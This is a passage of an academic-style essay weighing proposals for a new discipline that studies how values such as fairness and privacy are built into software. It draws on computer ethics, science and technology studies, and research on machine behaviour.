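# Proposals for a new discipline on how human values are built into software

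## What it means to put a value into software, and what makes a discipline

The study of values in software concerns how standards such as fairness, privacy and equality are turned into the rules, objectives and measurements that computer systems run on. Banks use such systems to choose borrowers, search companies use them to rank results, and chatbots use them to answer questions from very large numbers of people. The worry behind the subject goes back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interfere with had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) begins from his warning. Philosophers, sociologists, designers and software engineers have since worked on the subject, each group with its own vocabulary, and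 several researchers now propose making it a discipline of its own. Some of the disagreement over the proposal arises because people use both "value" and "discipline" loosely.

### Values, norms and moral judgements

A value is a general, lasting standard of what is good or important that people use to judge actions and outcomes. A norm is an expectation about how people behave in a particular setting or role. People uphold it by approving of those who meet it and penalising those who don't. A moral judgement is a verdict that something is right or wrong. It is more binding than most norms, and people blame or even exclude those who go against it.

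Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, give examples of a value (equality), a norm (disclosing one's sources) and a judgement (that lying is wrong). A teacher who marks every essay by the same standard, whoever wrote it, acts on the value of equality, and she can do the same on a jury or in a polling station. The norm that students list their sources applies to a particular role and kind of writing, and a student who forgets it loses marks. If a student invents a source, the teacher will say that he lied and that lying is wrong, and she would think so even if the school had no rule against it.

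The philosopher Philip Brey treats a norm as a rule that forbids, requires or allows something, often based on a value. In *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*, Brey (2009) gives the example of a web browser that refuses cookies, the small files websites use to keep track of visitors. The setting enforces the norm that sites should not collect information about their users, and so promotes the value of privacy. The norm is much easier to program than the value, because an engineer can write an instruction to refuse cookies but has no obvious way to write one for respecting privacy.

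"Value" also has two meanings. In philosophy, as Gabriel and Ghazavi explain, it generally refers to what ought to be promoted in the world. Designers tend to use Batya Friedman and David Hendry's definition, in which values are what people find important in their lives, especially in moral matters. Surveys can show what people find important, but not whether they ought to.

The theory of values that engineers borrow most often is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, which describes what people actually find important. *A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (2019) calls it the most cited and most widely applied classification, in the social sciences and beyond. Schwartz's summary of the theory (2022) describes values as beliefs, tied to emotion, about desirable goals. He distinguishes them from norms because they hold across situations, and says each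 person ranks them by importance. He identifies ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone). He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. A single act can hardly serve both power and universalism, for example, though one person may pursue each at different times. The circle has two broad oppositions, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others.

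*Identifying human values from goal models* (2023), an industrial case study, chooses Schwartz's theory over its rivals for three reasons: software engineers already use it widely, researchers have validated it in 83 countries, and it covers the other theories of human values. The first reason is one of convenience. Researchers now apply the theory to AI too. For *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), they gave 106 language models survey questions and converted the answers into a score for each model on each of Schwartz's ten values.

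*Value Imprint* (2024), which presents a way to audit the values in training data, objects that Schwartz's theory does not translate directly into AI behaviour or decisions. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, keeps Schwartz's ten values but adds others, because he did not develop the theory with human-AI interaction in mind. The first objection seems more serious, and it also applies to ordinary software. For example, a programmer who learns that a bank's customers rank universalism above power still does not know how the bank's software should assess loan applications.

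### From a concept to code

Operationalisation fills this gap by turning an abstract concept into something that a system can compute or a researcher can observe. Shahin, Hussain and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering*, define it for software as identifying human values and translating them into concepts concrete enough for engineers to implement, check and measure. The work starts with a concept, then moves to a chosen definition, an observable quantity, and finally a rule or objective in code. A bank that wants its loan software to be fair would go through these stages roughly as follows.

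1. **The concept.** The bank's managers, its applicants and its regulator all want fairness. At this stage they can agree, because nobody has yet said what the word means.

2. **The definition.** The bank now has to choose. It could say that fair software takes no account of an applicant's ethnic background. It could say instead that people who are equally likely to repay should get the same answer. Both are reasonable, and definitions of fairness can conflict with one another. Suppose the bank takes the second.

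3. **The observable quantity.** Nobody can observe how likely a person is to repay. The bank can observe whether past borrowers paid on time, so it uses their records to estimate a likelihood for each new applicant. Something goes missing here. The records cover only people who received a loan, and if loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one district, the bank knows very little about how those people would have done.

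4. **The rule or objective.** The programmers can write a rule, such as approving everyone whose estimated likelihood of repayment clears a fixed threshold. Or they can give a learning system an objective, meaning a quantity that the system adjusts itself to increase. The objective here might be profit from lending, minus a penalty whenever applicants with the same estimated likelihood get different answers.

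The finished program contains a threshold and a table of repayment records, and the word "fairness" may not appear anywhere in it. An applicant who complains that the system is unfair might be disputing the definition of fairness, the records or the threshold. The definition is a question for ethics and law, the records for statistics, and the threshold partly for engineering and partly for business, so people argue over which field the subject belongs to.

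### Three routes into a system

Operationalisation in that example is deliberate, but values also enter software without anyone going through those steps. The result is usually called an embedded value, which is an artefact's tendency to promote or hinder some value across its normal uses. Brey's example is a program that contains spyware. The program harms privacy in all its typical uses, whatever the user is trying to do. Brey does not claim that the program is to blame for this or that it is a moral agent.

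Brey discusses loan software that gives negative recommendations to people with ethnic surnames, an example from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, who published an early study of bias in computer systems in 1996. The software could come to do this in different ways.

A value could enter software through a designer's decisions about which facts the application form asks for, how the program sorts names, and what the loan officer sees first. These choices may have nothing to do with prejudice. Brey also mentions databases for matching donated organs to patients, which favour people whose names appear on the first screen over those further down. Presumably nobody wanted this effect, which arises because screens are small and some names have to come first.

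It could also happen through a written rule, a condition that someone states and the program applies to every case. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, relied on an intricate set of hand-crafted rules, and a lending program can work the same way. A rule that marks down certain surnames would be crude, but an auditor with access to the code could read it and object. But written rules cover only what the people who wrote them thought of.

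Training on data is the third route, and the hardest to inspect. Developers supply examples, and training adjusts the system until its outputs fit them. If the examples are past decisions by loan officers who distrusted applicants with certain surnames, the system will tend to reproduce that bias, even though no line of code contains a rule about surnames. Gabriel and Ghazavi trace many biases in machine learning to the data or to the way people selected and labelled it. They add that in areas such as credit, healthcare and education, these systems can compound disadvantage by obscuring its source.

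Real systems usually mix the three routes. For example, people choose the data a system is trained on and also write the threshold that turns a learned score into a refusal. None of the routes quite covers bias that emerges after release, which Friedman and Nissenbaum point out can happen when people use a system in a setting its designers did not intend. Brey gives the example of a cash machine with long written instructions, which shuts people out in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read. Studying only the code would not reveal this problem, because the machine is the same as it was elsewhere.

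Language models, the systems behind chatbots, acquire values mostly through training. A model first learns to predict how a piece of text continues, which does not by itself make it helpful or safe. Developers then collect preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person judged better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. They either make this adjustment directly from the comparisons or use a second model that learns to score answers as those people would. Increasingly, developers use another AI model, rather than people, to judge the answers.

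A record of this sort shows what a person chose but usually not why. One person may prefer an answer because it is honest (a moral judgement), another because it names its sources (a norm), and a third because it is short (a taste), but the three choices look the same in the data. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, warn that using preferences as a stand-in for values risks reducing complex, culturally situated concepts to binary choices.

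### What makes a discipline

"Discipline" needs to be defined as carefully as "value". Björn Hammarfelt collects the main definitions in an encyclopedia article for the International Society for Knowledge Organization. Armin Krishnan's definition lists six features: an object of research, a body of specialist knowledge, theories and concepts that organise it, a technical language, research methods, and an institutional form such as university departments and professional associations. The first five are intellectual, but sociologists put more weight on the last. For Stephen Turner, a discipline exists where people with degrees of a certain name hold the posts responsible for awarding those degrees, and where universities exchange students in what they recognise as the same specialism. Richard Whitley, whose *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences* is a standard work, describes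 disciplines as units of labour market control. Hammarfelt sides with the sociologists and treats a discipline as primarily an organisation that reproduces itself by training people.

Whether a subject counts as a discipline may also depend on its size. Jerry Jacobs uses the term only for subjects with degree-granting departments at many universities. That seems too strict, since even astronomy might not qualify, and Hammarfelt asks where to draw the line.

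A field is looser than a discipline. Its members coordinate their research and judge one another's work, but its boundaries need not match those of any department, and many members may work outside universities. A research programme is defined by shared ideas. The entry *research programs* in PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, traces the strict sense of the term to Imre Lakatos. For him, a research programme has a hard core of principles that its members do not give up and a surrounding belt of hypotheses that they may revise. People can pursue one for decades using other fields' methods and publishing in other fields' journals. In an interdisciplinary collaboration, researchers combine concepts and methods to address a particular problem but remain in their home departments. Hammarfelt remarks that almost every interdisciplinary gathering starts with the participants naming their disciplines.

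By these tests, work on values in software looks like a field at most. The 51 studies that Shahin and colleagues gathered appeared in 42 venues, and no author wrote more than two of them. The survey probably makes the work look more scattered than it is, because it stops at 2020 and leaves out purely technical research on privacy and security, as well as most research on fairness in machine learning. Even allowing for these gaps, studies from a discipline in Turner's sense would be less scattered.

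Fields sometimes become disciplines. Hammarfelt's examples are gender studies and library and information science. The latter began as a mixture of literary studies, psychology, sociology, computer science and other fields. But a discipline can expand without integrating its ideas. The historian Kurt Danziger described how psychology took over areas such as personality and motivation because they were easier to absorb institutionally than intellectually, and he thought this left the subject fragmented and incoherent.

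A proposal for a new discipline claims both that the subject has questions and methods which existing disciplines lack, and that it needs degrees, journals and posts of its own. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, and the participants in this debate divide accordingly. Some researchers want to found a new discipline because they think no existing one can follow a value all the way from concept to code. Others want to build on existing fields, chiefly science and technology studies (which examines how technology and society shape each other), computer ethics and human-computer interaction, because they think these fields already do this. A third group wants existing departments to teach the people who build software to recognise and handle the values in it.

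## The case for founding a new discipline

The case for a new discipline rests on three premises:

1. Values in software are a distinct object of study.
2. People who study values work far from engineering, and engineers work far from the study of values.
3. When the two groups collaborate, each keeps its own methods.

If all three are true, the argument goes, the subject needs a discipline of its own.

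Suppose the bank in the loan example hires a philosopher, who sets out several definitions of fairness and the objections to each. The engineers choose the definition they can compute from the repayment records. The philosopher doesn't know that the records leave out everyone the bank turned away, and the engineers have forgotten her objections by the time they set the threshold. Both have done good work by the standards of their own professions, yet nobody has checked whether the finished program is fair in the sense she meant. A new discipline would train people to make that check.

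Researchers in value alignment, who try to make AI systems follow human values, made almost exactly this argument in an online exchange that began with an essay comparing how to align AI with how to align companies, economies and governments. One reader concluded that alignment research should be its own discipline. The essay's author agreed, because the disciplines that study human values are generally very far from engineering, while those with an engineering mindset tend to be very far from studying values. But the author doubted that a new subject combining the two would go well under the standard methods of science, social science or philosophy.

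### Whether values in software are a new object

The essay gives some reason to doubt that the object of study is new. It describes every case of alignment as having the same five parts: a system, a model of it, an operationalisation of what people want from it, a theory linking actions to results, and practical know-how. When a government establishes property rights, for example, the system is a society, the model is a set of households and firms that buy and sell, the operationalisation is the sum of everyone's satisfied preferences, and the theory is microeconomics. When a breeder selects dogs for hunting, the operationalisation is hunting ability and the theory is genetics. Since the same description would also fit the bank's loan software, values in software look like one case of something much more general.

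The author then concludes that AI stands apart because it requires more precision. People can write economic regulations with only a limited understanding of what an agent is, and they can design a justice system without breaking ethics down into elementary concepts. People who build an AI system from scratch may have to understand agents more fully and break ethics down in this way. The author also considers AI's speed, the difficulty of correcting its goals once it is running, races between developers, and its possible ability to modify itself, but several of these are differences of degree. For instance, the founders of a fast-growing company may also fail to correct its goals in time.

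This seems right, and it applies to ordinary software too. A bank manager can tell her loan officers to be fair and leave the rest to their judgement, but a programmer needs a numerical definition of fairness. This need for precision doesn't by itself justify a new discipline, since philosophers and statisticians might be able to supply it within their own.

Computer ethicists had a similar dispute over whether their field had its own subject matter. In *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), the philosopher James Moor argued that computers are special because they are logically malleable, meaning that people can make them do anything they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and logical operations. New uses therefore keep appearing that no rules cover, and often the concepts are unclear as well. Before lawmakers could decide how to protect computer programs, they had to decide whether a program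 was an idea that nobody owns, an expression covered by copyright, or a patentable process. Moor also wrote about values that programmers build into software where users can't see them. His example was SABRE, American Airlines' reservation system, which sometimes suggested the airline's own flights when better ones were available.

Walter Maner, who gave computer ethics its name in the 1970s, ranked the reasons for studying the subject in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology* (1996). The weakest was that it makes professionals behave responsibly. The strongest was that the ethical problems computers create or transform are numerous and coherent enough to define a new field. Maner counted a problem as unique if it essentially involved computers, depended on one of their special properties, and would not have arisen without them. He took the lack of a satisfactory analogy from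 outside computing as a sign of uniqueness.

Deborah Johnson, who wrote an early textbook on computer ethics, thought that computers mostly produce new species of old moral problems. On her view, a bank that sells its customers' data raises a privacy problem, which people understood long before databases. The new species may still need careful study, because the computer changes how much data the bank can collect and how cheaply it can pass the data on.

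In *The Uniqueness Debate in Computer Ethics*, Herman Tavani (2002) pointed out a gap in the argument for uniqueness, because a technology can have unique features without raising unique ethical issues. In a cyberstalking case he discussed, the internet gave the stalker new ways to find out about his victim, but stalking was already wrong. Tavani also thought that computer ethics could be justified as a field even if it had no unique issues.

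If Tavani is right, a new object of study is not enough to justify a new discipline. The questions about it may be old, or existing methods may be able to answer them. Maner's requirement that the problems be coherent is also hard to meet, because fairness in lending, privacy in web browsers and honesty in chatbots have little in common as topics. They do share the process that leads from a concept to code, so a defender of the new discipline would do better to name that process as its object. The case for the discipline would then depend on whether existing fields can study the process, alone or together.

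### How far apart the two groups are

The best evidence of distance between the disciplines comes from *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), a review in *Nature* by 23 researchers from fields including computer science, economics and biology. They observed that the people who study how AI systems behave are mostly the people who built them. Engineers rarely receive formal training in experimental method, sampling or drawing causal conclusions from observation, let alone in social theory. Behavioural scientists are more likely to have that training, but less likely to be able to judge whether an AI technique suits a problem or to describe an algorithm mathematically.

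In a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine (*The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*), Iyad Rahwan, the computational social scientist who led the review, gave an example of what falls between the two. Suppose self-driving cars prevent 90% of fatal accidents. Among the deaths that remain, one carmaker's cars kill far fewer passengers than other companies' cars but twice as many pedestrians. Every component might pass its tests, and an engineer checking performance against a benchmark would miss the pattern. The cars in effect put passengers' lives ahead of pedestrians', although perhaps nobody at the company decided they should.

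But Rahwan added that economists or quantitative social scientists could discover this pattern without knowing anything about the engineering. If so, the example shows that more of them should study cars, but not that they need a new discipline to do it.

Rahwan also conceded that other disciplines study AI. He told Information Age, in *It’s time to study machine behaviour across disciplines, finds MIT paper*, that labour economists study its effects on jobs and political scientists study social media's influence on politics, but that they work "largely in silos". This is more plausible than saying that nobody studies the subject, but it is a weaker argument for a new discipline, since a conference or a joint research centre might be enough to bring these researchers together.

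By 2022 there were several such meeting places. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues traced machine ethics (how to build ethical decision-making into machines) and roboethics (how people should design and treat robots) back about fifteen years. They also listed newer work on fairness, accountability and explanation, and conferences where its authors meet. They thought this work often lacked cognitive science, which studies how people actually make moral decisions. This gap is much narrower than one between everyone who studies values and everyone who builds software.

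Individual researchers also cross the gap. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who directs the MINT Lab at Johns Hopkins University, began a six-month visiting research post at Google DeepMind in 2025. His career doesn't change what an ordinary computer science student learns, and the gap in training that Rahwan and his co-authors described may well remain. The premise that there is a gap seems broadly true of how people train, but less true of the researchers who already work on values in software.

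Some of the distance between researchers and the systems they study comes from secrecy and legal risk rather than disciplinary boundaries. Rahwan and colleagues noted that companies keep much of the most widely used code secret, as well as the data they train systems on, so outsiders often see only inputs and outputs. Researchers who create false accounts to test a platform may break its terms of service, and it was unclear whether they could face civil or criminal penalties. A graduate of a new department would have as much trouble getting the bank's lending records as a sociologist does now.

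### Whether collaboration leaves methods unchanged

The case for a new discipline depends most on the premise that philosophers and engineers cannot change each other's methods by working together. If they can, the distance between them is a reason to fund joint projects instead.

Some collaborations clearly fit the premise. The bank's philosopher supplied definitions, the engineers supplied a program, and both went on working as before. Awad and his co-authors describe a different sort, using the example of a kidney exchange, which matches donors to compatible patients. Maximising the number of transplants may not be a sufficient goal, because several sets of matches may achieve the same maximum while giving kidneys to different people, and somebody then has to decide who gets them.

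Under one proposal for organ transplants, researchers would first write the ethical principles in a form an algorithm can use. They would also study which features of patients ordinary people think should count, such as age or a critical condition. The algorithm would then maximise the number of transplants and use those features to break ties.

Next, the researchers would look at the results. Suppose the algorithm gives priority to patients in better general health, which seems reasonable, but the researchers find that this disadvantages poorer patients because they are more likely to have other illnesses. The engineers would then have to change the algorithm, and the ethicists would have to state a principle about poverty and illness that had been implicit in their judgements. They would repeat the process until the principles fitted people's considered judgements. This is a computational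 version of reflective equilibrium, the method in moral philosophy of adjusting principles and judgements until they agree.

As a result, the engineers could no longer treat the objective as given, and the philosophers would have to test their principles against statistics on who received a kidney. The example is hypothetical, so it shows that collaboration could change both sides' methods but gives little evidence of how often it does.

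Awad and colleagues cite David Marr's work as a precedent. Marr combined psychology, neuroscience and engineering to explain vision as an algorithm that turns one kind of information into another. They say engineers used what they learned about human vision to build machines that see, and that attempts to program such machines led to new hypotheses about the brain.

Marr's work became a model for cognitive science, a field in its own right, so a supporter of a new discipline could also cite him. But that history suggests that a good method can help to form a field, and it offers little support for founding the field first and hoping a method will follow. It is also only one case. None of these proposals compares a range of collaborations to see which of them changed how the participants worked. Without that comparison, the premise is little more than a plausible generalisation.

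### A new method or a new department

The alignment essay proposes something other than a department. A university could found a department of values and software next year and appoint philosophers, sociologists and engineers, who would go on publishing arguments, interviews and experiments. By Turner's test, which is based on degrees and posts, the subject would become a discipline once other universities did the same and hired one another's graduates.

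The author would probably still be dissatisfied, because every member of such a department could keep working by the standards of the field they trained in. The exchange describes a new discipline as a deeper innovation than a new subject area. Presumably this means shared standards for deciding whether a definition of a value is precise enough to build on, and whether a system built on it does what people wanted. Of the items on Krishnan's list, the author wanted new theories and methods, and cared little about institutional form.

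Others could want the department without the new methods, because it would create jobs for people turned away by both philosophy and computer science departments.

New methods don't always need new departments either. The essay's author notes that people working on practical steam engines discovered the laws of thermodynamics, and hopes that work on AI will lead to similar advances in the theory of knowledge and ethics. Thermodynamics brought new concepts and ways of reasoning, but universities didn't create departments for it. Physicists, chemists and engineers all teach it. A successful theory of how values become code might spread the same way.

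It is hard to judge the proposal further, because nobody in the exchange says what the new methods would be. The author says another researcher has taken up the task of finding out. In the one concrete suggestion, the reader proposed a science of proxies, the measurable stand-ins that people use for what they really want, and the author suggested examining failures of markets, governments and companies to see what people had been trying to achieve, which proxy they chose and how it failed. This sounds well worth doing, but it also sounds like something economists and historians could do with the methods they already have.

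### Five proposals compared

Other researchers have made proposals, some of them funded. In 2016 Kate Crawford, an AI researcher, and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the organisation Simply Secure, called for systematic measurement of AI's social and economic effects. Rahwan's group proposed the study of machine behaviour in 2019, and Awad's group proposed computational ethics in 2022. Lazar's lab promotes what it calls the normative philosophy of computing, the study of how people ought to design, use and govern computer systems. In an undated draft, Edelman and Tan proposed "thick" models of choice, which would include the shared values and norms behind people's preferences.

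| Proposal | Object | Method | What its authors want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawford and Whittaker's call | Social and economic effects of AI systems already in use | Empirical measurement | A research field |
| Machine behaviour | What machines do alone, in groups and with people | Experiments, observation and population statistics | An interdisciplinary field |
| Computational ethics | Human moral judgement and ethical decisions by machines | Stating ethics as algorithms, then revising them | A framework that existing fields can share |
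| Normative philosophy of computing | Norms for AI systems and for the people who use and govern them | Philosophical argument with some technical testing | A research programme |
| Thick models of choice | Choices shaped by shared values, norms and beliefs | New mathematical models | An academic movement |

Machine behaviour comes closest to a call for a discipline. Rahwan and his co-authors usually call it a field, though at one point they write of "the scientific discipline of machine behaviour". They give it an object of study and four questions, which they adapt from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. For a self-driving car that changes lanes, the questions would be roughly as follows. What in the car's algorithm and sensors triggers the lane change? How did the car acquire this behaviour in training? What does the behaviour achieve that makes cars of this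 type more or less common? How have earlier designs and human decisions shaped it?

Rahwan told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues had labelled a field more than invented one. He thought the label would make the work respectable, because people take an economist who studies human behaviour seriously but may think studying the machines involved is less important. The review included eminent co-authors partly for the same reason. The name therefore had an institutional purpose, even though the review asked for no departments. Its main suggestion for institutions was that universities and public funders could help design large studies across disciplines.

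Another objection concerns the name. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that treating machines as agents takes responsibility away from the humans who may be misbehaving. Rahwan and his co-authors answer that an owner is responsible when a dog bites someone, but that studying the dog is still useful. This answer seems adequate for questions of blame. But because the method starts from what a machine does, it could show that the cars kill more pedestrians, while judging whether that was an acceptable trade would still require ethics.

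Crawford and Whittaker's proposal has the same limit. Boing Boing's *We need a new science of measurement* presented it as a call for a new scholarly discipline, but in the passage it quotes they ask for "a strong research field" that would measure AI's effects. They complained that AI systems were entering important social institutions before anyone had rigorously studied their accuracy or their effects on people. Crawford and Calo (2016) argued along related lines in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. This research agenda is urgent, but it doesn't require a separate discipline. Economists and sociologists could already measure how loan software affects borrowers if banks gave them access.

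Awad and his co-authors ask for even less institutional change. They want to add cognitive science to existing fields rather than found a separate one. Yet their proposal comes closest to the process that a new discipline would study, because it goes from moral concepts to working algorithms and back.

Lazar's MINT Lab calls the normative philosophy of computing a research programme in its list of events, but a field in its *Philosophy of Computing Archive*. "Research programme" seems more accurate. In one project, the lab studies how anyone could know that an AI system has normative competence, the ability to recognise the practical reasons that apply to its actions and to act on them. The lab uses technical tests, but the question and much of the method come from philosophy.

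Edelman and Tan want to change microeconomics, game theory and related theories from within. They say these theories model people as having fixed preferences and no social context. They argue that this is harder to justify in the age of AI, because social media companies have shown how software can be used to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences, and because language models can now be used to interview people at scale about the values behind their choices. They compare the change they want with behavioural economics, which altered economics without leaving it, and think theirs could be much bigger.

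### What became of the proposals by 2026

Crawford cofounded the AI Now Institute in 2017, the year after she and Whittaker made their call. According to *To Solve the AI Problem, Rely on Policy, Not Technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the institute was meant to explore policy approaches to AI's social consequences. Its founding was a substantial result, although a policy institute falls short of a science of measurement.

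In 2019 Rahwan moved to Berlin to run a research centre for machine behaviour, the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. His web page about the work, *Machine Behavior*, lists later papers and a series of interviews. In 2022 Edmond Awad and his co-authors included machine behaviour among the new multidisciplinary fields, but Awad was affiliated with Rahwan's centre, so this was not an independent assessment. The centre can employ and train researchers, but universities, not Max Planck institutes, award doctorates, so its students earn theirs in other fields.

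Computational ethics has had a more mixed reception. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a 2025 survey, cites Awad's work among studies of how humans make ethical decisions, but excludes all such studies as outside its focus. One survey is limited evidence, and any survey has to leave something out, but this one keeps the division between machine ethics and human moral judgement that Awad and his colleagues had hoped to remove.

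The normative philosophy of computing has a lab, workshops and a newsletter. The lab opened at the Australian National University in 2022, held two workshops under that name in 2024, one with Yale Law School, and moved to Johns Hopkins in 2025. Of the 23 people on its team, 16 list philosophy as at least one of their fields, including all five doctoral students. Its members publish in philosophy journals such as *Noûs* and *Synthese* and at computer science conferences. It looks like a successful programme within philosophy with good connections to computing.

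Edelman and Tan's project is the hardest to assess. Their draft says that it would ideally be signed by a small group of academics, and its section for naming the project contains no name. Its ideas have spread further than the draft's unfinished state suggests, partly because the people behind these proposals keep working together. Lazar contributed to the draft. In February 2026, he, Tan, Sydney Levine and Josh Tenenbaum published a conference paper with others that proposes basing AI alignment on agreements that people with different interests would endorse. Levine was one of the two lead authors of the computational ethics proposal, and Tenenbaum signed both that proposal and the machine behaviour review.

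So researchers linked to four of the five proposals could write a paper together without belonging to a common discipline, which suggests that the subject can advance without one. It may also show that the work depends heavily on a few well-connected people and might not continue without them. None of the five proposals appears to have led to its own degree, unlike the 3A Institute in Canberra, which set out to create a new branch of engineering and taught a master's course.

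## What science and technology studies and computer ethics already explain

Opponents of a new discipline can argue that other scholars have been studying its subject for decades. Sociologists and historians in science and technology studies have described how a designer's choices limit what other people can do. Computer ethicists have debated whether their problems are unique to computers, and have worked out what it means for a program to favour a value and how to look for values nobody has noticed. Philosophers of technology have adapted these ideas to AI, and other researchers have a method for studying commercial systems whose owners keep the code secret. If this work is sound, members of a new department would spend much of their time rediscovering it.

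*Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, 2021) suggests that people outside these fields have already rediscovered some of their ideas. Scholars of technology had long argued that technology often changes society for the worse and can't solve every social problem, but most technologists and journalists had ignored these arguments. Both groups began to recognise them, or came up with them again, after news such as reporters' 2016 finding that an algorithm used in criminal courts wrongly marked black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate for white defendants. Green's account supports the claim that the knowledge existed, but it also shows how little of it had reached the people who write software. A new discipline could also fail to reach them.

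### The politics of a bridge

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), by the political theorist Langdon Winner, argues that technical objects can embody relations of power. Some technologies, such as nuclear power, require a particular social order or fit best with one. In other cases, people deliberately build the power relation into an object. In the field's most famous example, Winner said that Robert Moses, who ran much of New York's road and park building for decades, had some two hundred overpasses on Long Island built too low for buses. Poor and black New Yorkers depended on buses, so the bridges kept them away from Moses's parks and beaches without anyone having to turn them back.

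Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews. One was with an engineer who had worked for Moses, and the other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had noticed the low bridges and measured one at eleven feet at the kerb. Joerges knew of no earlier source for Moses's intention. A railway and a dense network of ordinary roads also served Long Island, so nobody needed the parkways to reach the beaches. With one exception, American parkways barred buses and lorries anyway, so Moses had little reason to pay for taller bridges. Joerges doesn't clear Moses, who vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and calls him an "undemocratic scoundrel".

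In *A Baleia e o Reator*, the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner still relies on Koppelman's testimony, which he takes from Caro. He also places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which according to Joerges was a separate motorway that Moses built alongside the parkways.

The reply weakens Winner's claim about intention more than his general argument. A low bridge keeps tall buses off the road beneath it whatever its builder intended. Even if Moses was only following the usual rule against buses, the bridges made that rule expensive to repeal. But the bridges were Winner's main example of deliberate design, so anyone who wants to show that designers build their politics into objects needs a better-documented example.

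Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar disagreed with Winner in different ways. Latour thought that a thing has power only through its connections with other things. His example was the automatic door closer, which makes a door hard to use for small children, the very old and anyone carrying parcels, whether rich or poor. Woolgar objected that Winner treats the effect of the bridges as settled, although people can dispute what any technology does. Latour's point applies well to software, since a low credit score does an applicant no harm until a bank uses it to refuse them. Woolgar's caution is useful, but Joerges complains that Woolgar's followers tend to discuss texts about bridges instead of the bridges themselves.

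In a 1992 essay, the sociologist Madeleine Akrich wrote that designers imagine users with certain skills, tastes and motives, and build this picture into the device. She called the built-in picture a script. She studied solar lighting kits made for developing countries. The makers used fixed lengths of wire and non-standard plugs to stop untrained owners from damaging the kits, but this also meant that owners couldn't easily adapt them to their own homes.

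The bank's loan software has a script too. If the application form has one box for an employer and one for a monthly salary, its designer had in mind someone with a steady job, and a childminder with six clients has to leave boxes blank or invent an answer. Akrich's method is to compare the user the designer imagined with the actual users, who may not follow the script.

### Consequences across many uses

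Helen Nissenbaum formulated the embedded values approach in 1998, and others in computer ethics took it up. They study the values in a computer system itself, apart from any particular use. The obvious objection is that technology is neutral, because a person can use a hammer to drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone, and these uses share hardly any effects.

Brey distinguishes a technology's central uses from its peripheral ones. People can use a petrol car as a barricade or a museum piece, but companies keep making cars because people drive them, and driving burns fuel, makes noise and moves at least one person at high speed. Brey regards consequences that recur across the central uses as built in, even though unusual circumstances or extra equipment can prevent them. If such a consequence harms a value, he calls it an embedded disvalue. A computer game can also express a value without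 promoting it, for example through prejudiced portrayals of characters, but Brey leaves that possibility aside.

He expects built-in consequences to be strongest in things that act on their own and have a fixed setting. By that standard, a spreadsheet has few, while the bank's loan software has many because it issues recommendations by itself and the same kind of user always uses it for the same purpose. In his version of Winner's bridge example, an overpass too low for buses on the main road to an island keeps out black citizens if most of them travel by bus while most white citizens drive. This argument depends on facts about roads and buses, some of which Joerges disputes, but not on what the builder intended.

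Intention also matters little in Friedman and Nissenbaum's work on bias, which Brey extends to values in general. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe biases that come from small screens or unexpected settings, as well as pre-existing bias, which comes from the attitudes of designers or their society. Even pre-existing bias can get into a program without the programmer knowing.

### Looking for values that nobody has noticed

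Brey built on this approach to develop a research method, which he called disclosive computer ethics. Most computer ethicists started with practices that people already argued about, such as copying software. Brey wanted them to also look for morally opaque practices, whose ethical problems go unnoticed because the practices are little known or appear neutral.

Research has three levels. At the disclosure level, researchers examine how a system affects a value, using only a rough definition of that value. At the theoretical level, they revise moral theory where the case shows that it is inadequate. At the application level, they use the theory to reach a judgement or recommend a policy.

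Brey cites Lucas Introna's argument that plagiarism detection software draws an artificial and unfair line between alleged plagiarists and everyone else. A university's program might, for example, count the strings of words that a student's essay shares with other texts. At the disclosure level, researchers would choose fairness as the value to study and find out whom the program flags. They might discover that it flags a student writing in her second language who has borrowed a few stock phrases, but misses a fluent writer who rewords a stolen argument. They would need a computer scientist to explain how the program matches text and a social scientist to find out what lecturers do with the results.

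The researchers turn next to theory. If plagiarism means taking credit for someone else's ideas, counting shared words measures it poorly, and the researchers have to say what fairness requires when the count misses the worse offence. They can then apply their answer, perhaps by recommending that no lecturer punish a student on the score alone, or that the university replace the program.

This covers much of the path from concept to code. Brey wanted ethicists, computer scientists and social scientists to do the disclosure work together, so he already knew in 2009 about the distance between their disciplines. Value sensitive design, a method for taking account of values while building a system, lets designers ask the same questions in advance. But Brey admitted that the idea of an embedded value still needed theoretical work, and he called for more case studies.

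Brey starts from a list of public values, including justice, freedom, autonomy, privacy and democracy. Introna objected that researchers should uncover whatever politics and interests a system contains, without deciding beforehand which values should take priority. Researchers who start from a list may miss something. But without one, they would still have to decide which of a program's thousands of details to report, and they would probably rely on values they hadn't stated.

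### When an AI system embodies a value

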